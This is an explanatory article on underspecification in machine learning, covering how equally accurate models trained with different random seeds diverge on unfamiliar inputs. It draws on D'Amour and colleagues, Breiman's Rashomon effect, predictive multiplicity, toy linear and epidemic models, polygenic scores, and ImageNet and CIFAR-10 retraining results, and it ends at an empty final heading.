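# Underspecification: why equally accurate neural networks behave differently on unfamiliar inputs

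## What underspecification is and how retraining reveals it

A procedure for training machine-learning models is underspecified when it can produce many different models that score about equally well on the ordinary test. These models behave almost identically on new inputs that resemble the training data, but can differ greatly on unfamiliar ones. The name comes from *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2022), which first appeared as a preprint in 2020. The statistician Leo Breiman described a version of the phenomenon in 2001.

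*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) describes two models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Both started from the same copy of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and learned from the same examples. The training runs differed only in the random starting values of the final layer and in the order of the examples. Both models scored about 84% on the standard test, but they behaved differently on sentence pairs with the subject and object exchanged. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor." One model accepted every such inference, while the other correctly rejected 66% of them. These two models were the extremes of a hundred runs, so a pair picked at random would usually differ less.

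Disagreement between two models on one unfamiliar construction does not show that training leaves behaviour on all unfamiliar inputs to chance. The same models may agree on a thousand other unfamiliar constructions. How much training constrains behaviour on unfamiliar inputs depends on how widely the models' behaviour varies, on which inputs it varies, and on whether anything in the training narrows that variation.

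### Training, testing and the random seed

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training usually starts from random weights. The computer runs the network on a small batch of labelled examples, measures the error, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it, and moves on to the next batch. The training pipeline is the full procedure, including the network's architecture, the optimizer (the rule for adjusting weights), all the settings, and the test used to decide whether the finished model is good enough. A run is one complete execution of the pipeline. Many current systems are trained twice, first on broad data (pretraining) and then on a narrower task (fine-tuning).

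To test whether a model is acceptable, practitioners set aside a random part of the data and keep it out of training. Because the split is random, the model's score on this held-out set is a fair estimate of its performance on new data from the same source, which is called in-distribution performance. D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, credit much of the field's success to routinely checking it. However, the estimate is an average and covers only that source. If a hospital buys a different camera or a lender moves into a new region, the inputs no longer come from the process that produced the training data. This change is called a distribution shift, and the new inputs are called out-of-distribution.

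A random seed is the number from which a computer generates a run's "random" choices, so the same seed yields the same sequence of choices. According to *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022), the seed of a neural network fixes the initial weights, the shuffling of the data before each pass, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training to prevent overfitting. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) also lists random alterations of the training examples, such as crops of an image. It adds that low-level computations can give minutely different results from one execution to the next. No seed controls this variation, and a practitioner can only switch it on or off. In one test of a single operation, the results differed by 0.003%.

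It matters surprisingly little which of these one varies. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained small language models in three groups of five. The standard deviation of the final loss (the error measure that training reduces) was 0.0082 when both initial weights and data order varied, 0.0076 when only the weights varied and 0.0072 when only the data order varied. Five runs per group are too few to rank the three figures, but the combined effect is fairly clearly smaller than the 0.0105 or so expected if the two sources acted independently. *The FID Lottery* (2026) makes a similar comparison for an image generator, scored by a standard measure of how closely generated pictures resemble real ones. Varying only the noise injected during training reproduced 77% of the full spread, varying only the initial weights 67% and varying only the data order 51%. These effects also overlap.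 A small disturbance is enough to change the course of a run, and further disturbances add less than they would alone.

A random seed is useful to researchers because it carries no information about the task. If a behaviour changes when only the seed changes, then neither the data nor the designer's decisions determined that behaviour.

### The definition

Write P for the training distribution, the process that generates pairs of inputs X and correct labels Y. A predictor f is a trained model regarded simply as a function from inputs to labels. A loss function ℓ gives the cost of predicting f(X) when the truth is Y. The risk of f is its average loss over P:

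R_P(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], for (X, Y) distributed according to P.

If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, R_P(f) is just the error rate. Training searches for an f with low risk, and the held-out test estimates what the search achieved. In the 2020 preprint, D'Amour and his co-authors call a pipeline underspecified when many of the predictors it could return have about the same, near-lowest risk. They write F* for this near-optimal set. With r for the lowest risk the pipeline can reach and ε for a small tolerance, one can put it as

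F* = {f that the pipeline could return : R_P(f) ≤ r + ε}.

Choosing ε requires judgement, because a difference of a tenth of a percentage point may matter much more in cancer screening than in photo tagging.

A large F* is harmless if all its members behave alike wherever people use them, because it then makes no difference which one the pipeline returns. It becomes a problem when they differ on inputs that matter, because R_P(f) depends very little on rare inputs and not at all on absent ones. If two predictors disagree only on a set of inputs that has probability δ under P, their error rates can differ by at most δ. For example, if the correct answer depended on an exchange of subject and object in one ordinary sentence in ten thousand, a model that got every such sentence wrong would lose at most 0.01 percentage points of accuracy on the standard test. If such sentences never occurred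 under P, the loss would be zero.

D'Amour and Heller describe the same thing as a gap between the requirements practitioners have in mind and those the pipeline enforces. Someone who builds a skin-disease classifier wants it to work on dark and light skin, under any reasonable lighting, for reasons a dermatologist would recognise, but the pipeline requires only good average performance on held-out photographs. A model that meets the wider requirements may well be in F*, but nothing in the pipeline favours it over the others.

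### Failures that every run should share

Models also fail in deployment for a reason that does not require multiple solutions. Doctors sometimes mark a suspicious mole with surgical ink before photographing it. In a collection of such photographs, ink predicts malignancy, so a classifier that uses the ink can beat one that ignores it. In a clinic where nobody draws on the skin, the classifier loses that advantage and performs badly. The ink is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in training but is not the feature the designer intended. In the 2020 preprint, this example illustrates structural failure, which arises when the best in-distribution model must rely on a cue that stops predicting the label in deployment.

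Retraining with new seeds would not fix this. Training rewards use of the ink in every run, so identically trained models should fail alike. Suppose instead that ink and the shape of the mole predict malignancy equally well in the training photographs, and that either is sufficient alone. F* then contains both models that rely on the ink and models that rely on the shape. One seed may produce the first kind and another the second, with the same held-out score. Only some runs will then fail in the new clinic, which makes this an underspecified failure.

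In a structural failure, none of the most accurate models works well in the clinic, so selecting among them more carefully does not help. The designer has to change the data or the problem. An underspecified pipeline, by contrast, may already be able to produce a good model, but it needs a further requirement to select that model.

However, inferring structural failure from uniform failure is less reliable than the reverse. All runs of a pipeline share an architecture and an optimizer, which give them a common inductive bias, a tendency to favour some models over others that fit the training data equally well. If the bias favours ink, every run may rely on ink even though shape would have worked just as well. The runs then all fail in the same way, as they would in a structural failure, even though the near-optimal set still contains models that would not have failed.

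### The retraining protocol

Nobody can list the members of F* for a modern network, so D'Amour and colleagues sampled from it. Their procedure is simple enough for any team that can train a model several times.

They first ran the same pipeline repeatedly on the same data with a small change each time, usually just the seed. For models that start from a pretrained network, the change can come at the fine-tuning stage, as with the two BERT models above. They then confirmed that the resulting models had nearly the same in-distribution score. This check is necessary because a failed run that scores badly everywhere is not a member of F* and so provides no evidence about it.

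Then came the stress tests, evaluations that probe behaviour which the ordinary test set does not check. There are three kinds.

A stratified test divides the test data by some feature and compares scores between the groups. One test of the dermatology models divided the data by estimated skin type. The overall average can stay the same when scores rise in one group and fall in another, but a stratified test shows both changes.

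A shifted test measures average performance on data from a distribution other than P. Researchers can create the shift, for example by pixelating photographs, or use data that is already shifted, such as eye scans from a type of camera absent from training.

A contrastive test works on individual examples. The researcher changes one detail that should not matter, such as the gender of a pronoun or the time of day in a medical record, and checks whether the prediction changes. This comes closest to showing which cue a model uses, because everything else in the input stays the same.

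The first thing to check is how widely the stress-test scores vary across runs, compared with the scores on the standard test. D'Amour (2021), in *Revisiting Rashomon*, a short retrospective on the project, reports that variability was substantially higher on the stress tests, sometimes by an order of magnitude. However, any finite test produces some spread by chance. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs of the smaller standard version of BERT on a task of recognising paraphrases. The error rate on the test set had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points across runs, but the estimated figure for the whole distribution behind that test set was only 0.21. Most of the apparent difference between runs came from which examples happened to be in the test. A small stress test can exaggerate differences between runs in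 the same way.

The second check is whether ordinary accuracy predicts the stress-test result. If the runs with slightly better held-out scores were also the robust ones, a practitioner could select a good model without any stress test. A weak correlation means that held-out accuracy can't be used to select a robust model. Selecting by held-out accuracy often brings little improvement even on ordinary test data. In the paraphrase experiment, the 15% of runs that did best on one held-out set beat the average on a second one by only 0.09 percentage points.

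Finally, the differences should be systematic, meaning that one run follows a consistent pattern over many examples and another run does not. Scattered errors with no discernible cause are only noise. The BERT model that accepted every exchanged sentence shows a systematic difference, since an accuracy of exactly zero on a whole construction is hard to reach by accident.

Researchers applied the protocol to image classifiers, medical imaging, language processing and clinical prediction, and found that the seed had substantial effects in every domain. They designed each test around a property that they considered practically important and that the ordinary test did not measure. That is the right approach for someone about to deploy a model, but it does not sample new situations at random, so the results cannot be used to estimate what share of a model's untested behaviour depends on the seed.

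The 2020 preprint presents the protocol as a conservative indicator of underspecification. Runs that differ only in seed probably reach a small part of F*. A slightly different architecture or learning rate might have produced equally accurate models with quite different behaviour. D'Amour conjectures that many successful applications have much larger sets of near-optimal models. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a study of arbitrariness in machine learning, accordingly concentrates on developers' design choices. A wide, systematic spread across seeds is therefore good evidence that the pipeline is underspecified for the behaviour in question, but a narrow spread is much weaker evidence that it isn't, because seeds may miss the models that differ. Researchers can look for those models by deliberately changing the training.

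The seed also makes it harder to compare models. If two runs of the same model can differ significantly, a significant difference between two models may not show that one is better. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) examines this problem in medical imaging. Its simulations add the variance between seeds to the usual statistical comparison, which raises the evidence needed to claim superiority.

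### The Rashomon effect and predictive multiplicity

In "The Two Cultures", Breiman (2001) named the existence of many different models with nearly equal accuracy the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which witnesses to the same incident tell very different stories. His simplest example is a regression that may use any five of thirty variables. There are about 140,000 such regressions, and typically many of them come within 1% of the lowest error, each implying that a different set of variables matters.

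Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, with new random initial weights each time, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. D'Amour admits that he noticed this smaller version of his own experiment only after finishing his. Breiman did not stress-test his networks because he was concerned with explanation. If a scientist fits one good model and uses it to identify the important variables, the result may depend on which good model the scientist happened to fit. Rudin (2025) restates the point in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, arguing that data modellers cannot determine which of many equally good models generated the data.

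D'Amour compares underspecification to the identification problem in causal inference, where several causal explanations fit the same observations and more observations of the same kind cannot separate them. He calls the comparison inexact, but uses it to argue against Breiman's suggested fix of averaging many models. Averaging often improves stability and ordinary accuracy, but averaging contradictory causal explanations rarely yields the true one. His group also found that when runs vary widely on a stress test, the averaged model can do worse than the best single run.

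Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, moved the concern from explanations to decisions about people. A prediction problem exhibits predictive multiplicity when competing models, meaning classifiers in a given class whose training error is within ε of the best one's, assign conflicting predictions. Ambiguity is the share of individuals whose prediction at least one competitor would reverse. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if a single competitor replaced the best model. On the COMPAS data about criminal defendants, a model 1% less accurate than the best reversed the predictions for over 17% of individuals, and the choice among competitors affected 44%. More recently, *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) emphasises that a person's classification can depend solely on which near-optimal model an auditor selects.

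These conflicts concern the training data itself, where accuracy limits how common they can be. If two models give different yes-or-no answers about the same case, one of them must be wrong, so they can't disagree on more cases than their combined number of errors. Marx and colleagues derive the corresponding bound, which is that discrepancy is at most twice the best model's error rate plus ε. For example, two models that are each wrong on 2% of cases disagree on at most 4%. This reasoning applies only to the cases on which the error rates were measured. A 2% error rate on the ordinary test therefore doesn't limit how often the two models disagree on inputs from an unfamiliar source, where nobody has measured their errors.

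## Simple models in which equal accuracy leaves predictions open

Two models can agree perfectly on the ordinary test and disagree by any amount elsewhere, even if each has only two weights. Take a model that predicts w1x1 + w2x2 from two input features, x1 and x2. Suppose that the two features happen to be equal in every training example, and that the correct answer y equals x1. The squared error on an example is then

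(w1x1 + w2x2 − y)² = x1²(w1 + w2 − 1)².

The error is zero whenever the weights add up to 1. The weights (0.5, 0.5), (1, 0) and (30, −29) all fit the training data perfectly. They also score perfectly on held-out data from the same source, so more data of the same kind would not help choose between them.

Gradient descent, the standard training method, moves each weight in proportion to how fast the error falls as that weight changes. Here the error depends only on the sum of the weights, so both weights always move by the same amount. Their sum goes to 1, and their difference, w1 − w2, stays at its starting value. For example, a run that starts at (0.3, −0.1) ends at (0.7, 0.3), and a run that starts at (−0.2, 0.4) ends at (0.2, 0.8), with each weight increasing by 0.4 in both runs. On the input (1, −1), which never occurs in training, the first run predicts 0.4 and the second predicts −0.6.

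For any weights that add up to 1, the prediction is

(x1 + x2)/2 + (w1 − w2)(x1 − x2)/2.

Only the second term depends on the starting weights, and it is zero when the two features are equal. If the training inputs all lay between 0 and 1, the input (100, 100) would be far outside that range, yet both runs predict 100. On (1, 0.9), which is much closer to the training data, they predict 0.97 and 0.92. The two runs' predictions therefore differ only when x1 and x2 differ, however far the input is from the training data.

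### What the data fix and what the algorithm fixes

The data do not determine w1 − w2, but the training algorithm can. If both weights start within 0.01 of zero, their difference is at most 0.02 and training does not change it, so every run ends close to (0.5, 0.5) and predicts roughly 0 on (1, −1). Weight decay leads to nearly the same weights from any starting point. It adds a penalty λ(w1² + w2²) to the error, which shrinks both weights a little at every step. The data push the sum back up towards 1 but have no effect on the difference, which shrinks to zero. With λ = 0.01 and inputs whose average square is 1, both weights end at about 0.4975. The data still do not determine the difference, but the pipeline is no longer underspecified, because it can return only one of the models that fit.

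With weight decay, every run predicts about 0 on (1, −1). This is wrong if x1 determines y, because the correct answer is then 1, and also wrong if x2 does, because the correct answer is then −1. The prediction also depends on the units. If someone records the second feature in millimetres instead of centimetres, x2 becomes ten times x1 in training, and the smallest weights that fit are 1/101 and 10/101. The prediction for the same physical input, now written (1, −10), moves from 0 to −0.98. The change of units makes the model rely mostly on the second feature, although it adds no information about the task.

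The same reasoning applies to linear regression with any number of weights. *Direction Matters* (2020) explains that gradient descent never moves the weights in a direction orthogonal to all the training inputs, so it ends at the perfect fit closest to its starting weights. If the weights start at zero, this is the perfect fit with the smallest weights. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows that a vanishingly small weight-decay penalty selects the same fit.

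Neural networks follow this rule only in part. According to *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression* (2020), very wide two-layer networks behave almost like linear models during training and end near the perfect fit closest to their starting weights. But those weights are usually random and not very close to zero, so the closest fit can change with the random seed. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) studies a small model built from two ReLU units, which pass positive values on and replace negative ones with zero. On high-dimensional data, its solution is close to the one with the smallest weights but cannot match it exactly. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (2026) finds that in another simplified family, the solution depends on the starting weights, the step size and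 the path that training takes, though in simulations it departed only slightly from the idealized result. Training can therefore favor some perfect fits over others and still produce different ones on different runs.

Real features are seldom exact copies. If x1 and x2 differ slightly, the data determine both weights, but only weakly. Gradient descent learns w1 − w2 at a speed proportional to the variance of x1 − x2. If the typical difference between the features is a hundredth of their typical sum, learning w1 − w2 takes about 10,000 times as long as learning w1 + w2. A run that stops once the test score looks good will end long before it has learned w1 − w2.

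Noise in the labels makes this worse, even for a method that solves for the best weights exactly. Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021), in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, give the expected error of ordinary linear regression with n features, m training examples and label noise of variance σ²:

σ² · n/(m − n − 1) · average of (rᵢ/λᵢ).

Here λᵢ is the variance of the training inputs along the i-th principal direction, and rᵢ is the variance of the new inputs along it. Without a shift, every ratio rᵢ/λᵢ is 1. Suppose there are two directions, one with variance 1 in both sets of inputs and the other with variance 0.01 in the training inputs and 1 in the new inputs. The average ratio is then 50.5, so the error is about fifty times as large as on familiar data.

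### An epidemic before its peak

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* uses a simple model of an epidemic to show weakly fixed parameters at work. The SIR model divides a population of N people into the susceptible (S), the infected (I) and the recovered (R). It has two parameters, the transmission rate β and the average number of days D for which an infected person stays infectious. The number of infected people changes at the rate

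dI/dt = βSI/N − I/D.

Early in an outbreak almost everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Different values of β and D produce nearly the same early curve if β − 1/D is the same.

Values of β and D that give the same initial growth rate can produce very different epidemics. In this model, the largest share of the population infected at any one time is 1 − (1 + ln R₀)/R₀, where R₀ = βD is the number of people an infected person would infect at the outset. Infections initially grow at a rate of 0.1 per day both when D = 1 and β = 1.1 and when D = 20 and β = 0.15, but the peak is 0.4% of the population in the first case and 30% in the second.

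D'Amour and colleagues demonstrated this by simulation. They generated an infection curve from the SIR equations, so their model was exactly right, and fitted β and D to the early part of the curve by gradient descent. Parameter pairs that fitted this part equally well gave forecast peaks orders of magnitude apart. The starting value of D determined which pair the fit returned, so the spread of the forecasts depended on how the researchers chose the starting values.

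Perfect data would determine the SIR model's parameters, unlike those in the two-weight example. Melikechi, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Limits of epidemic prediction using SIR models*, call a model structurally identifiable if only one set of parameters fits noise-free data, and practically identifiable if the parameters can be told apart in noisy data. The SIR model is structurally identifiable but often not practically identifiable. They simulated an epidemic with a true R₀ of 3, loosely based on New York City before the lockdown of March 2020, and fitted the model to 1,000 copies of it, each with different random noise. The estimates lay tightly along the line on which β − 1/D is constant, but the implied R₀ ranged from 1.88 to 5.01, even though the data ran until over half the population had caught the disease.

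They also derived an approximate lower bound on how far two such epidemics differ over time. The bound grows exponentially, so most of the evidence that could distinguish the parameters arrives late, when a forecast is less useful. *Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time* (2023) finds that the basic reproductive number (R₀) and the final size of an outbreak often remain poorly identified, while the initial growth rate and the height and timing of the peak are much better identified by the time the outbreak peaks.

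Epidemiologists can remedy this because they know what β and D mean. A clinical study can measure how long patients stay infectious, and once D is known, the early growth rate gives β. *A Systematic Computational Framework for Practical Identifiability Analysis in Mathematical Models* (2025) similarly reports that observing more variables made all the parameters practically identifiable in a model with an added stage for people who have caught the disease but cannot yet pass it on. The weights of a deep network rarely have meanings that an engineer could use to decide what to measure. The epidemic example also does not show that a network's poorly constrained combinations of weights matter as much as D does here, since many of them may have little effect on any input that people care about.

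### A shift aimed at one network

The random-feature model is closer to a neural network. It has one hidden layer with random, fixed weights W, and training adjusts only the output weights. For a given W the problem is therefore linear, and starting the output weights at zero or adding weight decay selects a single answer. This removed the difference between the two-weight runs, but it does not remove the effect of the seed here, because a new seed gives a new W, and so different features.

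D'Amour and colleagues analyse two such networks with independently drawn hidden layers, W₁ and W₂. In the limit of very large networks and datasets, the two have the same in-distribution error. They then shift the test inputs slightly, in a direction chosen with knowledge of W₁. This roughly triples the error of the network with W₁ and barely affects the error of the other. The result is mathematical, unlike the epidemic simulation, but it assumes idealized random inputs, and the paper's appendix only sketches part of the proof.

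The shift is adversarial, meaning that someone who knows the network chooses it to do damage. The result therefore shows that a small shift can harm one network but not its twin. It does not show how often a new camera or hospital would produce such a shift. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) usually finds a linear trend between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data, and treats adversarial shifts as a prominent exception.

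By contrast, Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington studied random-feature models under shifts that were not chosen to target a particular network. They assumed normally distributed inputs, a linear relationship between inputs and labels plus noise, and again the limit of very large networks and datasets. They proved that once a network has more hidden units than training examples, adding units never increases its error under the shift. Without weight decay, error under the shift is an exact linear function of in-distribution error across networks of different sizes.

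They also proved that the variance of the predictions, meaning how much the prediction for a given input changes when one redraws the hidden layer, the training data and the label noise, does not increase. In this setting, larger networks should therefore disagree no more on shifted inputs than smaller ones, and perhaps less. However, the variance includes the effect of new data as well as that of a new hidden layer, so it does not isolate the differences due to the random seed.

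*On the Benefits of Over-parameterization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Hao, Lin and colleagues, 2024) studies networks with ReLU units under the worst shift in an allowed set. The shifts can be about as large as the variation in the inputs, but they do not depend on the individual input. As the number of training examples grows, the avoidable part of the in-distribution error goes to zero, while the avoidable part of the error under the shift stays at a constant level. Adding hidden units or averaging several independently initialized networks reduces this remaining error. Since averaging identical networks would not change the error, some of it must vary from one initialization to another.

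None of these theorems covers a network that learns its hidden features. In a deep network, training also changes the early layers, so two runs that start from different random weights may end up with much the same features, or their features may grow further apart. The random-feature model cannot show which happens because its hidden layer never changes.

### A thousand genetic scores

The last of the three cases uses real data. A polygenic risk score predicts a trait by adding up the estimated effects of many genetic variants. People tend to inherit neighbouring variants together, a correlation that geneticists call linkage disequilibrium. Within one population, a variant that affects the trait and a neighbour that doesn't may predict it almost equally well, much as x1 and x2 did in the two-weight example. In a population with a different ancestry, the two variants may be less correlated,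 so they may no longer predict the trait equally well.

D'Amour and colleagues used records from UK Biobank, a large British health database, to build scores for the fluid pressure inside the eye. They grouped the relevant genetic variants into 129 clusters, so that variants in the same cluster were closely correlated. They then made 1,000 sets of features, each with a different choice of one variant from every cluster, and fitted a model to each set by ridge regression, which is linear regression with weight decay. The weight decay had no effect on which variant in a cluster a model relied on, because the researchers had already kept one and dropped the rest.

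All 1,000 scores performed about equally well on British participants held out from fitting. Their performance varied far more on "non-British" participants, and the correlation between performance in the two groups was only 0.135. The set of variants chosen by a standard rule slightly outperformed the randomly chosen sets on the British test, but not on the "non-British" one.

A low correlation is partly to be expected here, because the 1,000 scores are nearly tied on the British test and much of their ranking on it is therefore chance. British performance in general is still some guide to performance elsewhere, since a score that failed badly on British participants would probably fail on others too. But the British test gives very little help in choosing among well-fitted scores, because they perform almost equally well on it.

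A later study, *Fine-scale population structure and widespread conservation of genetic effect sizes*, compares UK Biobank participants of African and European ancestry. For 47 of 53 measured traits, the estimated effects of variants were highly similar in the two groups, with a correlation of 0.98. If the causal variants work the same way in both groups, a score that relied on them should transfer better than one that relied on neighbouring variants. This suggests that better choices were available, so at least part of the problem is underspecification rather than a structural failure.

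It can't be the whole problem, though, because a causal variant that is common in one population and rare in another explains less of the variation where it is rare, even if a model estimates its effect accurately. *Dissecting the Predictive Accuracy of Polygenic Indexes for Behavioral Phenotypes* attributes 82% of the loss of accuracy in people of African ancestry to the combined differences in linkage disequilibrium and in how common the variants are. The share was 34% for East Asian ancestries and 25% for South Asian ones.

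Much of the decline is also predictable. *Polygenic scoring accuracy varies across the genetic ancestry continuum* reports that accuracy falls steadily with genetic distance from the training group, with a correlation of −0.95 averaged over 84 traits. But Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Three Open Questions in Polygenic Score Portability*, find that genetic distance predicts accuracy poorly for individuals, and that socioeconomic measures explain about as much of the variation. The steady average decline is compatible with D'Amour's result, because equally accurate scores can all get worse in a new population but by very different amounts.

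The 1,000 scores differ in a choice that the researchers made before training, so their spread doesn't estimate how much a deep network would vary across seeds. The researchers could create this variation on purpose because they knew which variants were nearly interchangeable, but nobody has a comparable list for a deep network.

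## Image classifiers retrained with only the seed changed

Researchers can retrain a deep network with a different seed, but they can't swap its features by hand as they did with the genetic variants. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* reports two such retraining experiments on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

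In the first experiment, the researchers trained ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, from scratch 50 times, changing only the seed. In the second, they used BiT ("Big Transfer"), a larger network that Google had pretrained on about 300 million images. They fine-tuned the same pretrained copy on ImageNet 30 times, varying the seed and the rule for setting the starting weights of the new final layer.

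All the models were then evaluated on two kinds of stress test. ImageNet-C consists of ImageNet's test images with artificial damage, such as pixelation or blur, here at the strongest of five levels. ObjectNet consists of new photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions, angles and settings. The table gives the average accuracy in percent and, in brackets, the standard deviation across runs in percentage points.

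| Test images | ResNet-50 (50 runs) | BiT (30 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Low contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 runs score almost the same on ordinary photographs, but the standard deviation of their scores is 24 times as large on pixelated ones. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, the best and worst of 50 such runs would typically differ by about 11 points on the pixelated photographs, where the average score is only 20%.

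The ResNet-50 runs differ most on pixelated images, but not because those images are the hardest to classify. Low contrast and motion blur reduce accuracy even further, yet the runs differ only about a third as much on them. The runs of BiT, the larger pretrained model, vary less than ResNet-50's on pixelated images but more than twice as much on low-contrast ones.

The choice of pipeline matters far more than the seed. Switching from ResNet-50 to BiT raises accuracy on pixelated images by 36 points, or 15 times the standard deviation across ResNet-50 seeds. This fits the usual pattern across architectures, in which models that do better on ordinary images also do better on shifted ones.

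### Shared mistakes

Two runs with the same accuracy may get different images right, so D'Amour and colleagues also counted how often two runs gave different answers. Pairs of ResNet-50 runs disagreed on 16.0% of ImageNet test images and on 50.9% of ObjectNet images. Part of this increase comes from the choice of classes. ObjectNet covers only some of ImageNet's classes, and the pairs disagreed on 24.5% of ImageNet images from those classes. The unfamiliar photographs in ObjectNet roughly doubled that rate.

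Although two runs disagree on about half of all ObjectNet images, they also share many of their mistakes. They give the same answer on about 49% of the images, while each is right on only about 26%. They can't both be right on more than 26%, so they must give the same wrong answer on at least 23%. When one run misidentifies an object, the other therefore makes the same mistake at least 31% of the time. If the runs picked one of the 1,000 labels at random whenever they were wrong, their wrong answers would almost never match.

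By the same calculation, the BiT runs share a wrong answer on at least 22.7% of ObjectNet images, nearly half of each run's mistakes. This overlap is less surprising because all 30 runs started from the same pretrained network.

Disagreement also rises roughly in step with error. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 run is wrong on 24.1% of images and two runs disagree on 16.0%, a ratio of disagreement to error of 0.66. On ObjectNet, the ratio is 0.69. For BiT, the ratio rises from 0.46 on ImageNet to 0.53 on ObjectNet. So the runs disagree more on ObjectNet mainly because each makes more mistakes there, and only slightly because the mistakes are less alike.

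The shared mistakes do not depend on the seed, but the figures don't show what causes them. The training photographs or the architecture may lead every run to the same wrong label. Some objects may look like something else from an odd angle, in which case a person might make the same mistake.

### How much of the spread is luck

A test set is a sample of images, so a training run can score well on it by chance. Jordan (2023) set out to measure this effect in *Calibrated Chaos*, whose subtitle calls the variance between runs "harmless and inevitable". The revised version has a more neutral title, *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, and its abstract omits the earlier suggestion that variance is less of a practical issue than people had thought.

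The main experiment uses CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes, with 10,000 of the pictures reserved for testing. Jordan trained a nine-layer network 60,000 times for each of four training lengths, from no training to 64 passes over the data. After 64 passes, the average accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of about 0.15 points. The best run beat the worst by 1.4 points, a difference that researchers might easily mistake for a real improvement.

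To test whether some seeds produce better networks, Jordan split the test set into two halves of 5,000 images. If they do, the runs that do well on the first half should also do well on the second. The top quarter of runs on the first half beat the average there by roughly a quarter of a point, assuming accuracies follow a bell curve, but those same runs beat the average on the second half by only 0.02 points. The best run on the first half was not above average on the second. Picking the best of many seeds would therefore have barely improved accuracy on new images of the same kind.

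This holds only when training is long enough. With four passes over the data, a run that did well on one half usually did well on the other too, so the networks differed in quality.

### The independent-errors formula

The split test shows that luck dominates but does not give its exact size. For that, let εᵢ be the share of runs that get test image i wrong. From one run to the next, an error on this image is like the toss of a biased coin, with variance εᵢ(1 − εᵢ). An image that every run gets right, or every run gets wrong, contributes nothing. The test error is the average of n such tosses. If the tosses are independent of one another, its variance is

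(1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ).

For the 64-pass runs, the formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the observed value was 0.149. Errors on different images are also close to independent. For example, 36.2% of runs classified one image correctly, and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two were independent, 21.97% of runs would get both right, and 21.83% did. Among the nearly 50 million possible pairs of test images, only five departed from independence by more than two percentage points.

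If some runs are better than others, errors on different images tend to rise and fall together from run to run, and the observed variance exceeds the prediction. Jordan proves that this excess, multiplied by n/(n − 1), is an unbiased estimate of the variance in true accuracy, meaning accuracy on an unlimited supply of pictures from the same source. For fully trained runs, the resulting standard deviation was 0.033 points, and about 95% of the observed variance came from the particular 10,000 test images. For the four-pass runs, the formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.22 points, but the observed value was 0.56, which leaves a true standard deviation of 0.52.

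The spread in test-set accuracy can therefore be a poor guide to the spread in true accuracy. Doubling the learning rate, the size of each training step, from its best value raised the standard deviation on the test set only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but it raised the estimated variance in true accuracy fivefold. The contrast was starker when BERT was fine-tuned on the paraphrase task, where luck accounted for most of the standard version's spread. The larger version had a standard deviation of 2.24 points on the test set and 2.08 in true accuracy, so most of its spread was real.

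On any finite test, some variation in scores between runs is due to chance. Suppose the runs are calibrated, meaning that when a share q of them calls an image positive, the image is positive with probability q. On such an image, a randomly chosen run is wrong with probability 2q(1 − q), and the variance of its error is half that, q(1 − q). If the true accuracy hardly varies between runs, the variance of the test score for a two-class problem is then about half the error rate divided by the number of test images. With a 5% error rate and 10,000 test images, this gives a standard deviation of 0.16 points. Jordan checked the rule on 511 two-class versions of CIFAR-10, and it explained 99.6% of the variation in their measured standard deviations. If calibration holds, a practitioner can therefore estimate the chance variation from a single run.

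Jordan (2024), in *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU*, repeated the measurement with a different network and a much faster training method. Across six settings with 10,000 runs each, the test-set deviation was 0.116 to 0.157 points, while the true deviation was only 0.018 to 0.037. None of these runs lasted more than 20 passes, so the small true deviation seems to depend on how far training has converged rather than how long it lasts. The replication has the same author and dataset as the original measurement, and it includes no unfamiliar images.

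### Equal accuracy with different answers

Runs with nearly the same accuracy can still give different answers. In Jordan's longest CIFAR-10 training runs, which lasted 128 passes, two runs with different seeds disagreed on 5.19% of test images, about as many as a typical run gets wrong. The error rate is stable because the mistakes average out over thousands of images, but the seed may still determine how a network classifies a particular image.

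Training runs can diverge even when they share a seed. Jordan also compared pairs of such runs, after multiplying a single starting weight in one of them by 1.001. They disagreed on 5.14% of the images, almost as much as runs in which every source of randomness differed. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Altıntaş, Kwok and colleagues (2025) also find that extremely small disturbances reliably make otherwise identical runs diverge. The disturbance has to come early, because its effect shrinks rapidly as training continues.

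### What remains under distribution shift

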